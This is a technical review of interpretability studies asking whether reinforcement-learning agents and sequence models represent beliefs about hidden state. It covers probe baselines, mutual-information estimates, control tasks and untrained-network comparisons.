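Hiding the intention completely makes a cleaner experiment. In *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, Cao (2026) placed two agents at the bottom of a small grid with three corridors leading to three goals at the top. Each agent received a private goal, was penalised for colliding with its partner, and could learn the partner's goal only by watching it move. The recurrent network kept a vector of 32 numbers for each of the grid's 63 squares, an architecture taken from research that decoded planned moves in the puzzle game Sokoban.

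Cao trained logistic regressions to predict the partner's corridor from the agent's memory and scored them by *macro F1*. For each class, this measure combines the share of cases that the probe finds with the share of its predictions that are correct, and then averages the results over the classes. The score rose from 0.344 at the first step, about chance for three corridors, to 0.903 five steps later. The low starting score suggests that neither the starting positions nor the agent's own goal revealed the partner's goal.

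The high score at the end is harder to interpret because, after five steps on a grid this small, the partner may already have been in its corridor or right in front of it. A probe would then need only the partner's position, which the agent could see. The most informative steps are those where the partner's past moves favour one corridor but its current position doesn't. Comparison with a probe on the current observation at each step would show when the memory begins to help.

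Cao also tried to change what the agent believed about its partner by adding the probe's direction for a particular corridor to the memory. This slightly shifted the probabilities of the next action but didn't change the agent's longer-term behaviour. Only one of the three corridors produced a larger shift than a random direction. Cao's preferred explanation is that the policy reads the partner's goal from different directions in the memory than the probe does. Another explanation is that the policy doesn't use the goal and just avoids the partner's visible position. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

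The two agents also shared the same weights. Cao points out that the apparent representation of the partner's goal could be a by-product of this, because an agent might predict its partner's behavior from what it would do in the same position. Cao plans to train the agents separately.

A follow-up used agents that had a memory of only 64 numbers and cooked together in the game Overcooked. Adding a direction associated with dishes reduced the team's score by 20 points. The disturbance affected the agent, but almost any large disturbance might lower the score, so the drop isn't evidence that the agent had a belief about its partner.

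Other researchers train part of the system to predict intentions. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), a network learns from labelled examples to predict a partner's intentions in Overcooked, such as picking up an onion. This may help agents cooperate, but decoding intentions from that network would not show whether agents learn to represent them from reward alone.

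### Models that learn by predicting play

Representing hidden facts about other players is more directly useful to a model that learns to predict their moves than to an agent that learns from reward. If a player's goal affects its next move, inferring the goal improves the prediction. An agent that learns from reward benefits from inferring the goal only if the goal changes what the agent should do.

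Kamel and colleagues trained their poker transformer in this way, by having it fill in missing parts of written records of poker hands. The six simulated players in these hands differed in how readily they bluffed, called and raised. The researchers hid every other player's private cards when they probed the model for the first player's chance of winning.

Kamel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59, which means that the probe explained about 35% of the variation in the chance of winning. Much of that chance depends on the player's own cards and the shared cards on the table, which the model could see. A probe given only those cards would be the natural baseline. The pattern across layers also fits the simpler explanation that the probe relied on information about the visible cards. The chance of winning was easiest to decode from the earliest layers, which are closest to the input,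 and became harder in later ones. Kamel and colleagues suggest that later layers discard whatever isn't needed to predict the text.

Kamel and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that a model needs a belief about the opponents' cards to predict poker actions well. If the model has such a belief, probes should recover it, each new bet should update it according to Bayes' rule, and editing it should change the predicted actions. They report neither probing for the opponents' cards nor editing such a belief, so their experiments do not test the central claim about hidden cards.

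*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* provides better evidence of inference about a hidden fact. Its transformer learned to predict the moves of expert agents on a 7 by 7 grid with eight coloured squares. Each expert had to complete a sequence of subgoals, each of which was to visit a particular pair of colours in order. The model was given the grid and the expert's moves but never the subgoals. With four possible subgoals, guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

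The linear probes' accuracy rose from 30% to about 50% halfway through the network, the opposite of the pattern in the poker model. The early layers contained the same observations, but probes on them barely beat chance, so the network must have done part of the inference about the subgoal itself. The probes also became more confident in the correct subgoal as the expert made more moves, as they should if they were reading a belief.

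The researchers then tested whether they could control the model. For each subgoal, they trained a small linear change to the activations that made the model act as if it were pursuing that subgoal. By applying these changes in the right order, they led the model through longer sequences than it had seen in training. The changes worked best in the middle of the network, although probes could decode the subgoal all the way to the final layers, so a layer where information is easy to decode is not always a good place to influence behaviour. Because the researchers trained the changes to produce the right actions, the experiment shows that they can steer the model towards a subgoal, but not that the model normally uses the information the probes decode.

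Even 50% is lower than the accuracy an ideal observer could reach. No colour belongs to two subgoals, and the experts step only on the colours they need, so an expert's subgoal is certain from the time it reaches the first colour of a pair until it reaches the second. If getting to the first colour takes as long as getting from there to the second, an ideal observer would be right on at least a quarter of the steps before the first colour and on every step between the two, for an average of at least 62.5%. Either the model had not inferred everything it could from the history, or it had stored some of what it inferred in a form that a linear probe could not read.

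## Comparing memory with the exact Bayesian belief

In a small simulated environment, researchers can run the exact belief filter alongside the agent and compare its output with the agent's memory at every step. Nobody can compute the exact belief for a game as complex as capture the flag or Dota 2. Lambrechts and colleagues made this comparison with agents trained only on reward, and found that the agents' memories contained more information about the belief as the agents improved. This finding is easy to over-read, because their measure can't distinguish a memory that holds a belief from one that holds the raw history, and one of their main tasks required the agents to remember only a single bit.

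### A maze and a mountain

In the T-Maze, the agent starts at one end of a corridor, and a treasure lies around the corner at the other end, either up or down. The first observation reveals which, and the rest of the corridor looks the same everywhere, so the agent has to remember that observation until it reaches the junction. The agent gets a reward of 4 for reaching the treasure and −0.1 for a wrong turn or a bump into a wall. Lambrechts and colleagues used corridors of length 50 and 100. In a third version, also of length 50, each move had a 30% chance of going in a random direction, so the agent could no longer work out its position by counting steps.

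In Mountain Hike, the agent crosses a square map towards a summit. It observes only a noisy measurement of its altitude, and its movements are noisy too. The reward at each step is the altitude relative to the summit, which is never positive, so the agent should climb quickly and keep to the ridges. In a harder version, the agent starts facing one of four directions without knowing which.

The agents learned by recurrent Q-learning, in which a recurrent network estimates the Q-function from the history. Training moves the estimate for the action just taken towards

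r + γ max_{a′} Q(h′, a′)

where r is the reward received and h′ is the history one step later. Lambrechts and colleagues compared five types of recurrent cell: the LSTM, the GRU, the minimal gated unit (MGU), and two "bistable" cells designed for long-lasting memory (BRC and nBRC). They trained each type four times in each environment.

### Measuring information about a belief

In the T-Maze, the belief is a list of probabilities, one for each state, and Bayes' rule gives it exactly. Mountain Hike has infinitely many possible positions, so Lambrechts and colleagues approximated the belief with a particle filter, which keeps a weighted sample of possible states. After each action, the filter draws states in proportion to their weights, moves each one using the simulator's noisy dynamics, and reweights it by how likely the new observation is in that state.

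They then estimated the mutual information between the memory state and the belief, or how far, in bits, knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The probabilities needed to calculate it are unknown for a trained network, so the researchers used a neural estimator called MINE. It trains a second network, T, to score pairs of memory states and beliefs. Some pairs come from the same moment in an episode, and others come from shuffling. Training maximises

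(average of T over true pairs) − ln(average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

With unlimited data, this quantity is a lower bound on the mutual information for any T. Dividing it by ln 2 converts it to bits.

The T-Maze without random moves can be used to check the estimator. A corridor of length 50 has 51 positions, including the junction, and the treasure can be in two places, so there are 102 states before the agent makes its final turn. An agent with a perfect memory always knows which state it is in. If it visits all the states equally often, the mutual information is log₂(102), or 6.67 bits. The best trained networks reached about 6.5 bits. For a corridor of length 100, the maximum is log₂(202), or 7.66 bits, and the best networks reached about 7.0.

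### Information and return

Both the return and the mutual information rose during training. Lambrechts and colleagues calculated the linear correlation and the rank correlation between them. The pooled figures cover all five cell types.

| Environment | Linear, pooled | Linear, by cell type | Rank, pooled | Rank, by cell type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, length 50 | 0.82 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.64 | 0.40–0.78 |
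| T-Maze, length 100 | 0.53 | 0.36–0.69 | 0.67 | 0.46–0.71 |
| T-Maze with random moves | 0.55 | 0.29–0.80 | 0.64 | 0.37–0.66 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.43–0.74 | 0.30 | 0.14–0.59 |
| Mountain Hike, unknown direction | 0.60 | 0.30–0.67 | 0.62 | 0.23–0.69 |

The pooled correlations partly reflect differences between cell types. In the last environment, the linear correlation within four of the five types was 0.45 or less, compared with 0.60 when all types were pooled.

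Even the figures for a single cell type combine measurements from different stages of training. Any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated, whether or not one depends on the other. Comparing networks after the same amount of training avoids this problem, and Lambrechts and colleagues report some comparisons of this kind. In the T-Maze of length 50, cell types with higher returns at a given stage also had higher mutual information. In the longer maze, the MGU overtook the BRC on both measures after about 2,000 episodes.

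Another complication is that each agent's own policy produced the episodes used to measure its memory. An untrained agent that keeps bumping into the wall at the start of the maze visits only two states, so its belief varies by at most one bit, and the mutual information can't exceed that. Learning to walk down the corridor raises both this limit and the return, even if the memory gets no better.

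An experiment largely rules out this explanation for one type of cell, the GRU. Lambrechts and colleagues measured the mutual information in episodes where between 0% and 100% of the actions were random. When all actions were random, the policy that produced the episodes was the same throughout training. The mutual information still rose, so the network must have changed how it processed the same kinds of histories. More random actions lowered the mutual information, which suggests that the memory worked best in situations like those the agent normally encountered.

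### One bit to act, almost seven to predict the return

In the mazes without random moves, none of the networks that Lambrechts and colleagues trained reached the maximum return with less than about 5 bits of mutual information between memory and belief. They conclude that an optimal policy requires a minimum amount of information about the belief, but the task itself doesn't impose one.

The maze's formal definition includes a separate observation for the junction, so the agent can act optimally by going right until it sees the junction and then turning towards the treasure, without knowing how far along the corridor it is. A memory that held only the cue and the current observation would have 1.28 bits of mutual information with the belief and would be enough to achieve the maximum return.

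The networks probably stored much more because Q-learning trained them to predict the return as well as to choose actions. Lambrechts and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.98, so with x steps left to the junction, the best possible return is

4 × 0.98^x

The value a network has to predict is 1.46 at the start of a corridor of length 50 and 3.92 one step before the junction. To predict it accurately, the network has to keep track of its position, which accounts for 5.67 of the 6.67 bits. The location of the treasure accounts for the remaining bit.

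The training objective therefore determines how much of the belief is worth keeping. Without discounting, every position in the corridor would have a value of 4, so counting steps would no longer help. An agent that used its memory only to choose actions wouldn't need to count either. Lambrechts and colleagues expect similar results for agents trained by policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly, because those agents' value functions also approach the optimal one. That seems plausible for the part of an agent that estimates values, but less so for a separate network that only chooses actions.

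### Information the agent doesn't need

To test whether training favours useful information, Lambrechts and colleagues added one or four extra hidden variables to the environments. Each variable drifted at random and had no effect on the reward, but the agent received a noisy observation of it at every step.

The memory generally gained information about the original variables during training and lost information about the extra ones. In the T-Maze, both changes continued long after the GRU agents had reached the optimal policy. The BRC was an exception in the T-Maze, where it did not lose information about the extra variables. With four extra variables, it also gained no information about the maze and performed badly.

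The fall was also far from complete. With four extra variables in the T-Maze, the GRU's memory still contained more information about them than about the maze. The network could have held much of this information without running a belief filter for the useless variables. Once the exact filter for such a variable settles, it gives a weight of about 0.62 to the latest observation and 0.38 to everything before it, so a network that only passed its current input into memory would have a good deal of information about this belief.

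### Beliefs, histories and accessible information

Mutual information depends only on which memory states occur with which beliefs, not on how the memory encodes the belief or what else the memory contains. In the cue task, for example, the memories of the count agent and both agents that store the raw cues each have 2.00 bits of mutual information with the belief after three cues.

The T-Maze without random moves is a poor test of whether an agent's memory holds a belief or a history. An optimal agent has only one possible history for each of the 102 states, so a record of the history and a belief about the state are the same thing. The belief is also always certain, so the result can't show whether the memory represents uncertainty. The maze with random moves and the two versions of Mountain Hike are better tests of that, and the best policies there also had high mutual information between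 memory and belief, at least 4.5 bits in the maze.

In principle, even an untrained network's memory could have the maximum mutual information with the belief. If every history led to a slightly different memory state, the memory would determine the belief exactly, however hard it was to read. The estimates in these experiments rose during training partly because the estimator is a limited network, with two hidden layers of 256 units, trained on 10,000 samples, and can detect only the differences it learns. The results are therefore best understood as showing that training made the belief easier for a moderately powerful decoder to extract. Untrained networks may also have lost some information, if the trace of an early observation became too small for the computer's arithmetic to preserve.

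### Mapping states in both directions

A stricter test is whether the belief also determines the memory. It should if the memory stores only the belief, but not if the memory stores the full history.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared agents' memory with the exact Bayesian belief in both directions. Meta-training gives an agent a new task in each episode, drawn from a fixed distribution. It might have to predict the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, or choose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. The hidden state is the bias or the payout chances, which the agent has to infer within the episode.

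The researchers chose 10 prediction tasks and four slot-machine tasks, called bandits, all with known optimal solutions. To predict coin flips, the optimal agent needs only the numbers of heads and tails so far. For a bandit, it needs the numbers of wins and losses on each machine, or similar running statistics if the payouts are continuous. The trained LSTMs behaved almost identically to these optimal agents.

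To compare the memories, Mikulik and colleagues proceeded as follows.

1. They gave both agents the same inputs for 20 steps and recorded their states.
2. They reduced the LSTM's memory to its two to four main directions of variation, as many as the optimal agent has numbers in its state.
3. They trained a neural network to map the LSTM's states to the optimal agent's states, and another to map them the other way.
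4. On new episodes, they measured how far each mapped state was from the true one, and how much an agent's output changed when it started from the mapped state.

Mapping the LSTM's memory to the optimal agent's state worked well by both measures. In the other direction, the mapped states sometimes produced noticeably different outputs. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the memory keeps distinctions that the belief discards, such as the order of heads and tails. The training does not penalise keeping these distinctions.

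The procedure may also have contributed to the difference. When the researchers loaded a mapped state into the LSTM, they set all but its few main directions to their average values. Those other directions accounted for 3% to 12% of the variation in the trained memories, and the network may have used some of that variation.

A successful mapping from a trained network's states to the optimal agent's also doesn't show that training produced the match, because in the bandit tasks the states of untrained networks often mapped about as well. The researchers attribute this to a "reservoir effect", in which the states of a large random network follow a different trajectory for each history, so a decoder can compute the belief from them. The outputs distinguish trained from untrained networks better, because an untrained network doesn't act like the optimal agent.

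*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to tasks in which the hidden state can change. In one, the agent chooses between two doors, one hiding a treasure and the other a tiger, and can give up some reward to listen for the tiger first. Agents trained only on reward came close to the optimal return in most tasks, but the belief did not determine the state of their recurrent layer. Near-optimal behaviour therefore doesn't imply a memory equivalent to the belief.

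The agents trained on reward alone also received lower returns in two of the tasks, the hardest version of the tiger task and a bandit with 11 arms. In the bandit, one of the first ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. The eleventh gives 1 or less, but the amount reveals which arm gives 5. The agents learned to pull the eleventh arm first but did not use this information consistently. Agents of a similar design that also learned to predict their observations and rewards solved both tasks. In these tasks, the agents trained on reward alone lacked a good belief rather than storing one in a different format, although it is hard to tell how much poor memory and poor exploration each contributed.

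### Probabilities or log-odds

Researchers who compare a memory with the belief also have to choose how to express the belief. The usual choice is a list of probabilities, but Zhao and colleagues give a reason to look for logarithms instead. Let w be the vector of logarithms of the unnormalised probabilities, called logits. Exponentiating these values and dividing by their sum gives the belief. The exact update is

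w′ = log(T_a exp(w)) + log O(o | ·)

where T_a contains the transition probabilities for action a, and the last term is the log-likelihood of the new observation in each state.

When each action moves every state to a different state with certainty, like a step around a ring, T_a only rearranges the entries of the vector, so the logarithm and the exponential cancel:

w′ = T_a w + log O(o | ·)

The update is then linear and needs only one memory unit per state.

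If a memory holds log-odds, a linear regression onto the probabilities is the wrong probe. For the count agent, whose memory is proportional to the log-odds, this regression has an R² of 0.95 after three cues but still makes large errors. It predicts a probability of 0.67 instead of the correct 0.8 for a net count of one, and an impossible 1.02 for a net count of three. Logistic regression fits exactly because it models the log-odds as a linear function of the memory.

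Kamel and colleagues offer an argument for the opposite choice. The probability of a future event is the average of its probabilities in each possible state, weighted by the belief:

P(event | history) = Σ_s b(s) P(event | s)

This is linear in the probabilities but not in the logits, as is the expected return from a fixed plan. Probabilities are therefore a useful representation for a network that has to output such predictions through a linear layer, while logits are useful to store in a linear recurrent layer. Neither argument is enough to predict what training will produce, so it is safest to fit both kinds of probe and report both scores.

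Zhao and colleagues' experiments show that the best format for updating a belief may not be the best for acting on it. They designed a game on a ring of 12 positions where the agent sometimes slips or overshoots. A policy given the exact logits learned slowly and unreliably because the values kept drifting further below zero. The policy achieved the best returns in the experiment when they converted the same logits to probabilities.

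An approximate filter also did well. At each step, it shrinks the old logits by a fixed fraction before adding the new evidence, so it can recover after an unexpected move. As random moves become rarer, its errors in identifying the current state shrink at the same rate as the exact filter's. But its logits differ from the exact ones, so if an agent's memory worked like this filter, a probe for the exact belief might score poorly even though the agent plays well.

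### Belief geometry in transformers

The most detailed matches between a network's activations and exact beliefs come from transformers trained to predict the next symbol in a sequence. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, generated sequences of the letters A, B and C from a process with three hidden states. Each belief about the current state is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty that the process is in one particular state. Different sequences lead to different points, which form a fractal.

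Shai and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the transformer's 64 final activations to the belief, and the same fractal appeared in its predictions. It also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression couldn't have produced the pattern from arbitrary activations.

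In that process, however, the probabilities of the next letter have much the same geometry as the beliefs, so a network that represented only its next prediction could show a similar geometry. Shai and colleagues separated beliefs from predictions by using a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the transformer's representations followed distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they followed distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). The network had kept distinctions that would matter only for later predictions, as an agent in the T-Maze remembers the cue.

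The regression recovered this second geometry only from all the layers together, not from any single layer. The additional inputs gave the regression more opportunity to assemble the belief rather than read it from the network. Shai and colleagues also cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the same task perfectly without a linear representation of the belief. The task therefore doesn't require such a representation, although training tends to produce one.

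The match doesn't always keep improving with longer training. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 small transformers on the three-letter process for 10 million steps, ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had. The error of a linear belief probe fell smoothly along with the prediction error. In one network trained for 100 million steps, the probe's error later rose and then began to level off. A finite transformer can't represent the exact belief, and Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was approaching a nearby representation.

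A network can represent a belief at every position without updating one belief into the next. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how a one-layer transformer computes its beliefs. Its attention mechanism starts from the average distribution over states and adds a separate correction for each earlier letter. Older letters get less weight, and in one example each letter counted 0.55 times as much as the one after it. This produces a different fractal from that of the exact beliefs, and the rest of the layer turns it into a close match. The transformer recomputes its belief from the stored sequence each time, whereas a belief filter would need only the previous belief and the new letter.

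These networks learned to predict their input, so the results may not carry over to agents that need to keep only what affects their rewards. The literature seems to contain no direct tests of belief geometry in agents trained on reward alone. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) studies how post-training affects a language model's belief state, but such a model has already learned to predict text. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) is more relevant because its networks learned to estimate future reward. Kuo and colleagues came closest to showing the geometry by plotting their agents' states beside the exact beliefs. In the two-armed bandit, agents trained on reward alone reached nearly the optimal return, but their states resembled the beliefs less closely than those of agents that had also learned to predict.

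## Ruling out the probe and the untrained network

Hennig and colleagues decoded much of the exact belief from recurrent networks trained only to predict reward, and did about as well with some networks whose recurrent weights were random. A probe can therefore score well for reasons other than what the agent has learned. The current observation may already reveal the fact being probed for, or the probe may have learned the task from its labels. The memory may also contain the fact only because recurrent networks retain traces of their inputs, even without training. Researchers have a separate check for each of these.

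### Probing the inputs

To check whether the current observation explains a probe's score, researchers fit a second probe to the observation alone. In the cue task, a probe on the latest cue is right 80% of the time and a probe on a good memory is right 89.6% of the time, so only the 9.6-point difference is evidence that the agent remembers anything.

The input probe should be at least as powerful as the memory probe. Matiisen and colleagues' linear probes, for example, scored close to chance on the raw observations, but a nonlinear probe might have matched the score from the network's activations.

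A baseline that includes earlier observations is harder to interpret. An agent computes its memory from the history, so an ideal decoder with the full history would always do at least as well as a probe on the memory. If the probe does worse than such a decoder, that isn't evidence that the agent lacks a map or a belief about hidden state.

Wang and colleagues compared several input baselines with their probes, which predict when a language-model agent needs to compress its history or recall something from it. The table gives the area under the ROC curve.

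| What the predictor sees | Compression | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Context length, turn number and last tool used | 0.758 | 0.549 |
| Word frequencies in the recent text | 0.616 | 0.610 |
| Embedding of the recent text | 0.546 | 0.594 |
| Activations, model given the recent text only | 0.776 | 0.761 |
| Activations, model given the full context | 0.831 | 0.765 |

The recent text is the task description and the last two rounds of interaction, about a quarter of the full context. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it unfair to compare the text baselines with the full-context activations. But activations from the recent text alone also beat both text baselines by a wide margin, so the missing text can't explain the gap.

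The evidence is stronger for recall than for compression. Context length, turn number and tool predict compression almost as well as the activations from recent text do. A probe given both these facts and the activations would show how much the activations add. The baselines also don't rule out that the text contained the information. Another language model labelled the agents' records, so a good enough reader of the text could probably reproduce the labels.

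### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with many parameters can learn a task from its labels, using the memory only to tell one situation from another. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this in language models. The real task in one of their experiments was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the *control task*, they drew a random label for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever that word occurred. A language model has no reason to encode these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. They defined

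selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and obtained these results, in per cent:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units does nearly as well on arbitrary labels. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence about the language model. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units made the probe more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by randomly switching off units during training, did not reliably help.

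To use this method on an agent, researchers need to attach the random labels to something that recurs across episodes, as words recur across sentences. In a grid world, for example, they could give each cell a random label and train the probe to predict the label of the agent's current cell. Giving each episode a random label won't work, because the probe can't learn the test episodes' labels during training and will score at chance however large it is.

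Shchendrigin and colleagues used a different check, shuffling all the labels. This can expose leaks between the training and test data, but it doesn't measure how well a probe memorises, because shuffled labels follow no consistent rule to memorise.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity, arguing that control tasks are too unlike real ones. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. It reports a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one, even though other tests in the paper suggested that this probe learned little by itself.

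This objection matters for agents because a memory that records the history in detail makes random labels easier to learn. Low selectivity may then be due to a detailed memory, an overly powerful probe, or both. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that requires less probe tuning. It measures how compactly one could transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations, and the result is worse when the probe is hard to learn.

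High selectivity doesn't show that the agent computed the belief, either. Suppose the slot agent stored 20 cues instead of three. A linear probe on the slots would have only 21 parameters, too few to memorise random labels for thousands of histories, so its accuracy on the control task would be near 50%. It would almost always predict the treasure's location correctly, so selectivity would be close to 50 points, even though the probe was adding up the cues itself. Control tasks detect memorisation, but not a simple calculation by the probe that works equally well on new episodes.

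### What a random network remembers

The untrained-network baseline addresses the possibility that any recurrent network would have produced the same score. Engineers have long exploited the memory of random networks in a method called *reservoir computing*. Lukoševičius and Jaeger (2009), in *Reservoir Computing Approaches to Recurrent Neural Network Training*, trace it to 2001, when Wolfgang Maass and Herbert Jaeger proposed versions of it independently. One creates a large recurrent network with random weights, the reservoir, and never changes them. The network receives a sequence of inputs o_t, and its activations m_t follow

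m_t = f(W_in o_t + W m_{t−1})

where W_in and W are the random weights and f is a nonlinear function. Linear regression then fits the weights of a readout,

y_t = W_out m_t

so that y_t matches a desired output. Fitting a linear probe to an untrained network's memory is the same procedure.

It works because past inputs echo through the network. If f simply returned its argument and the network started at zero, the activations would be

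m_t = W_in o_t + W W_in o_{t−1} + W² W_in o_{t−2} + …

Each past input adds its own pattern to the memory. If every input is a single number and the patterns are linearly independent, a linear readout from 50 units can recover all the inputs of a 50-step sequence exactly. With a nonlinear f, the network also mixes the inputs in many ways, and the readout can combine these mixtures to approximate complicated functions of the history, including a belief.

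Traces of past inputs usually fade in an untrained recurrent network. In the linear case, if each step shrinks old patterns by a tenth, an input from 14 steps ago keeps 23% of its strength. If each step halves them, it keeps less than 0.01%. Memory also depends on how the network is wired. *Improved memory in recurrent neural networks with sequential non-normal dynamics* (2019) reports that, after 100 steps, linear decoders recovered the first input better from an untrained network wired as a chain than from one with random orthogonal connections. A single untrained network is therefore a poor guide to what untrained networks in general can remember.

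For the baseline, researchers feed the trained agent's inputs to a network with the same architecture but random weights, then fit a new probe to that network's memory. Wijmans and colleagues' agents without vision clearly beat this baseline, but other trained networks don't. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) studied a network that had learned to build drug-like molecules step by step. Linear probes on its activations predicted a molecule's size with an R² of 0.996 and almost perfectly detected whether it contained a halogen. Probes trained on random labels scored at chance, so these results weren't due to memorisation.

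An untrained network of the same architecture nevertheless came within 0.036 of the trained one's R² on all 11 properties. For drug-likeness, the property that training had rewarded, R² was 0.581 without training and 0.586 with it. The network isn't recurrent, but the explanation is similar, because each property follows from the molecule's structure, which the network receives as input. Only the trained network could build good molecules, so it had learned something that these probes couldn't detect. A S and colleagues tried just one set of random weights, but with gaps this small, others would probably lead to the same conclusion.

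In other comparisons, trained networks do much better than untrained ones. *Reason to Play* (2026) used the activations of language models to predict the brain activity of people playing video games. Activations from trained models predicted it 6.4 to 6.9 times better than those from models with the same architecture and random weights.

### Networks that learned to predict reward

Hennig and colleagues combined the untrained baseline with exact beliefs, using two tasks that other researchers had given to mice. A mouse smells an odour and receives a drop of liquid as a reward 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. The reward always comes in Task 1, but in Task 2 it is omitted on 10% of trials, with no signal that the trial is over.

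The researchers divided time into steps of 200 milliseconds. At each step, the network observed an odour, a reward or nothing. Of the task's 25 hidden states, 14 tracked the time since the odour while a reward was on its way, and 11 tracked the wait between trials. In Task 2, the belief right after the odour gives a probability of 0.1 that no reward is coming. If no reward has arrived by the time half of all rewards would have, this probability rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.45), or 0.18. After step 14, the last step at which a reward can arrive, it is 1.

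Each network was a GRU with 50 units and a linear output V_t, its estimate of the discounted future reward. Training reduced the square of the *reward prediction error*,

δ_t = r_t + γV_{t+1} − V_t

where r_t is the reward and γ was 0.93. The networks took no actions and never received the hidden state or the belief as a target. In these tasks, the true value is a weighted sum of the 25 probabilities in the belief. The belief is therefore enough to predict value, but a network only has to output a single number.

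The trained networks' prediction errors were almost identical to those of a model that used the exact belief. They also showed the same pattern as the mice's dopamine neurons, which responded more weakly to later rewards in Task 1 and more strongly to them in Task 2. The belief explains this difference because a longer wait makes the reward more certain to arrive at any moment in Task 1, but suggests in Task 2 that it isn't coming.

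Hennig and colleagues then fitted linear regressions from the 50 units to the 25 probabilities and tested them on new trials. They did this for 12 networks on each task.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief R² before training | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Belief R² after training | 0.61 | 0.67 |

Training clearly made the belief easier to decode, but decoding it from the untrained networks already gave about three-fifths of the final score. Logistic regressions that predicted the true hidden state gave a similar result. After the networks were trained, the regressions' log-likelihood approached that of the exact belief, which is the highest possible.

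Networks with only two units also learned to predict value well, but much less of the belief could be decoded from them. This is partly unavoidable, since a linear regression from two units can vary its 25 outputs along only two directions. The result still shows that a network can solve this prediction problem without a full linear code for the belief, though larger networks came closer to having one.

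### Returning to rest

Hennig and colleagues also tested whether the networks' states changed as beliefs do. They looked for *fixed points*, states that stay the same as long as the network observes nothing. During the wait between trials, an odour is equally likely at every step once a minimum delay has passed, so the belief stays constant until an odour arrives. Most trained networks likewise had a single fixed point corresponding to this wait.

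The researchers started each network at its fixed point, gave it one odour and no reward, and counted the steps until its activity returned to that point. They repeated the test with a reward and no odour. In Task 2, the exact belief returns 15 steps after an odour, when a reward is no longer possible, and about 10 steps after a reward, when the minimum delay ends. The networks trained on Task 2 behaved much the same way. In Task 1, an odour never occurs without a reward, so nothing in training required the networks to return promptly. All of them took longer to return after an odour than any network trained on Task 2.

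Hennig and colleagues' most revealing comparison was with networks designed to be good reservoirs. These had random orthogonal recurrent weights, multiplied by a gain that controlled how long activity lasted after an input, and only their output weights were trained. With a suitable gain, they predicted value in Task 2 about as well as fully trained networks, and the belief and the hidden state could be decoded from them about as well. But at the best gain, 1.9, they took around 200 steps to return to rest after an odour and about as long after a reward. Every fully trained network took longer after an odour than after a reward, as the belief does.

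The return times separated the two kinds of network because they don't depend on a fitted decoder. A regression can pick out the useful part of the activity and cancel the rest, so it can read a belief that settles after 15 steps from activity that lasts for 200. The return time depends on all of the activity, including the parts a probe would ignore. Checking whether successive decoded beliefs obey the belief filter wouldn't have this advantage, because if a probe reads the belief accurately from a reservoir at every step, its outputs will follow the filter too.

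The test is better evidence that training adapted a network's memory to the timing of the task than that the network encodes the belief. Passing doesn't establish that it does, since even the two-unit networks returned later after an odour than after a reward. A network could also fail the test while encoding the belief perfectly, if its memory also contained an unrelated, slowly fading trace.

Researchers also have to design a new test of this kind for each task. The 15 and 10 steps come from this task's schedule of odours and rewards. In the cue task, the belief should never return to its starting point after the cues disappear, so a short return time would be a fault.

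Another mouse task shows that a test can mislead when it is applied to a new task. Rewards were small or large in blocks of five trials, and the mouse had to infer the current block from the rewards. The belief therefore has two fixed points, one for each kind of block. The trained networks seemed to have two as well, but their state slowly drifted from one to the other. The drift took longer than any wait in the training data, so it did no harm there. Counting fixed points alone would have made the networks look less belief-like than they were in practice.

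### An order for the checks

The cheapest checks come first, since a failure there can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. **Shuffle the labels.** If the probe still beats chance on new episodes, the test data has leaked into the training data, and no other score means anything until that is fixed.
2. **Probe the inputs** with a decoder at least as powerful as the memory probe. If it matches the memory probe, the score is no evidence of memory. Researchers can then look only at steps where the fact is out of view.
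3. **Run a control task.** If selectivity is low, try a smaller probe. A score that survives is more convincing, while one that collapses may have come from the probe, or from a nonlinear code that the smaller probe can't read.
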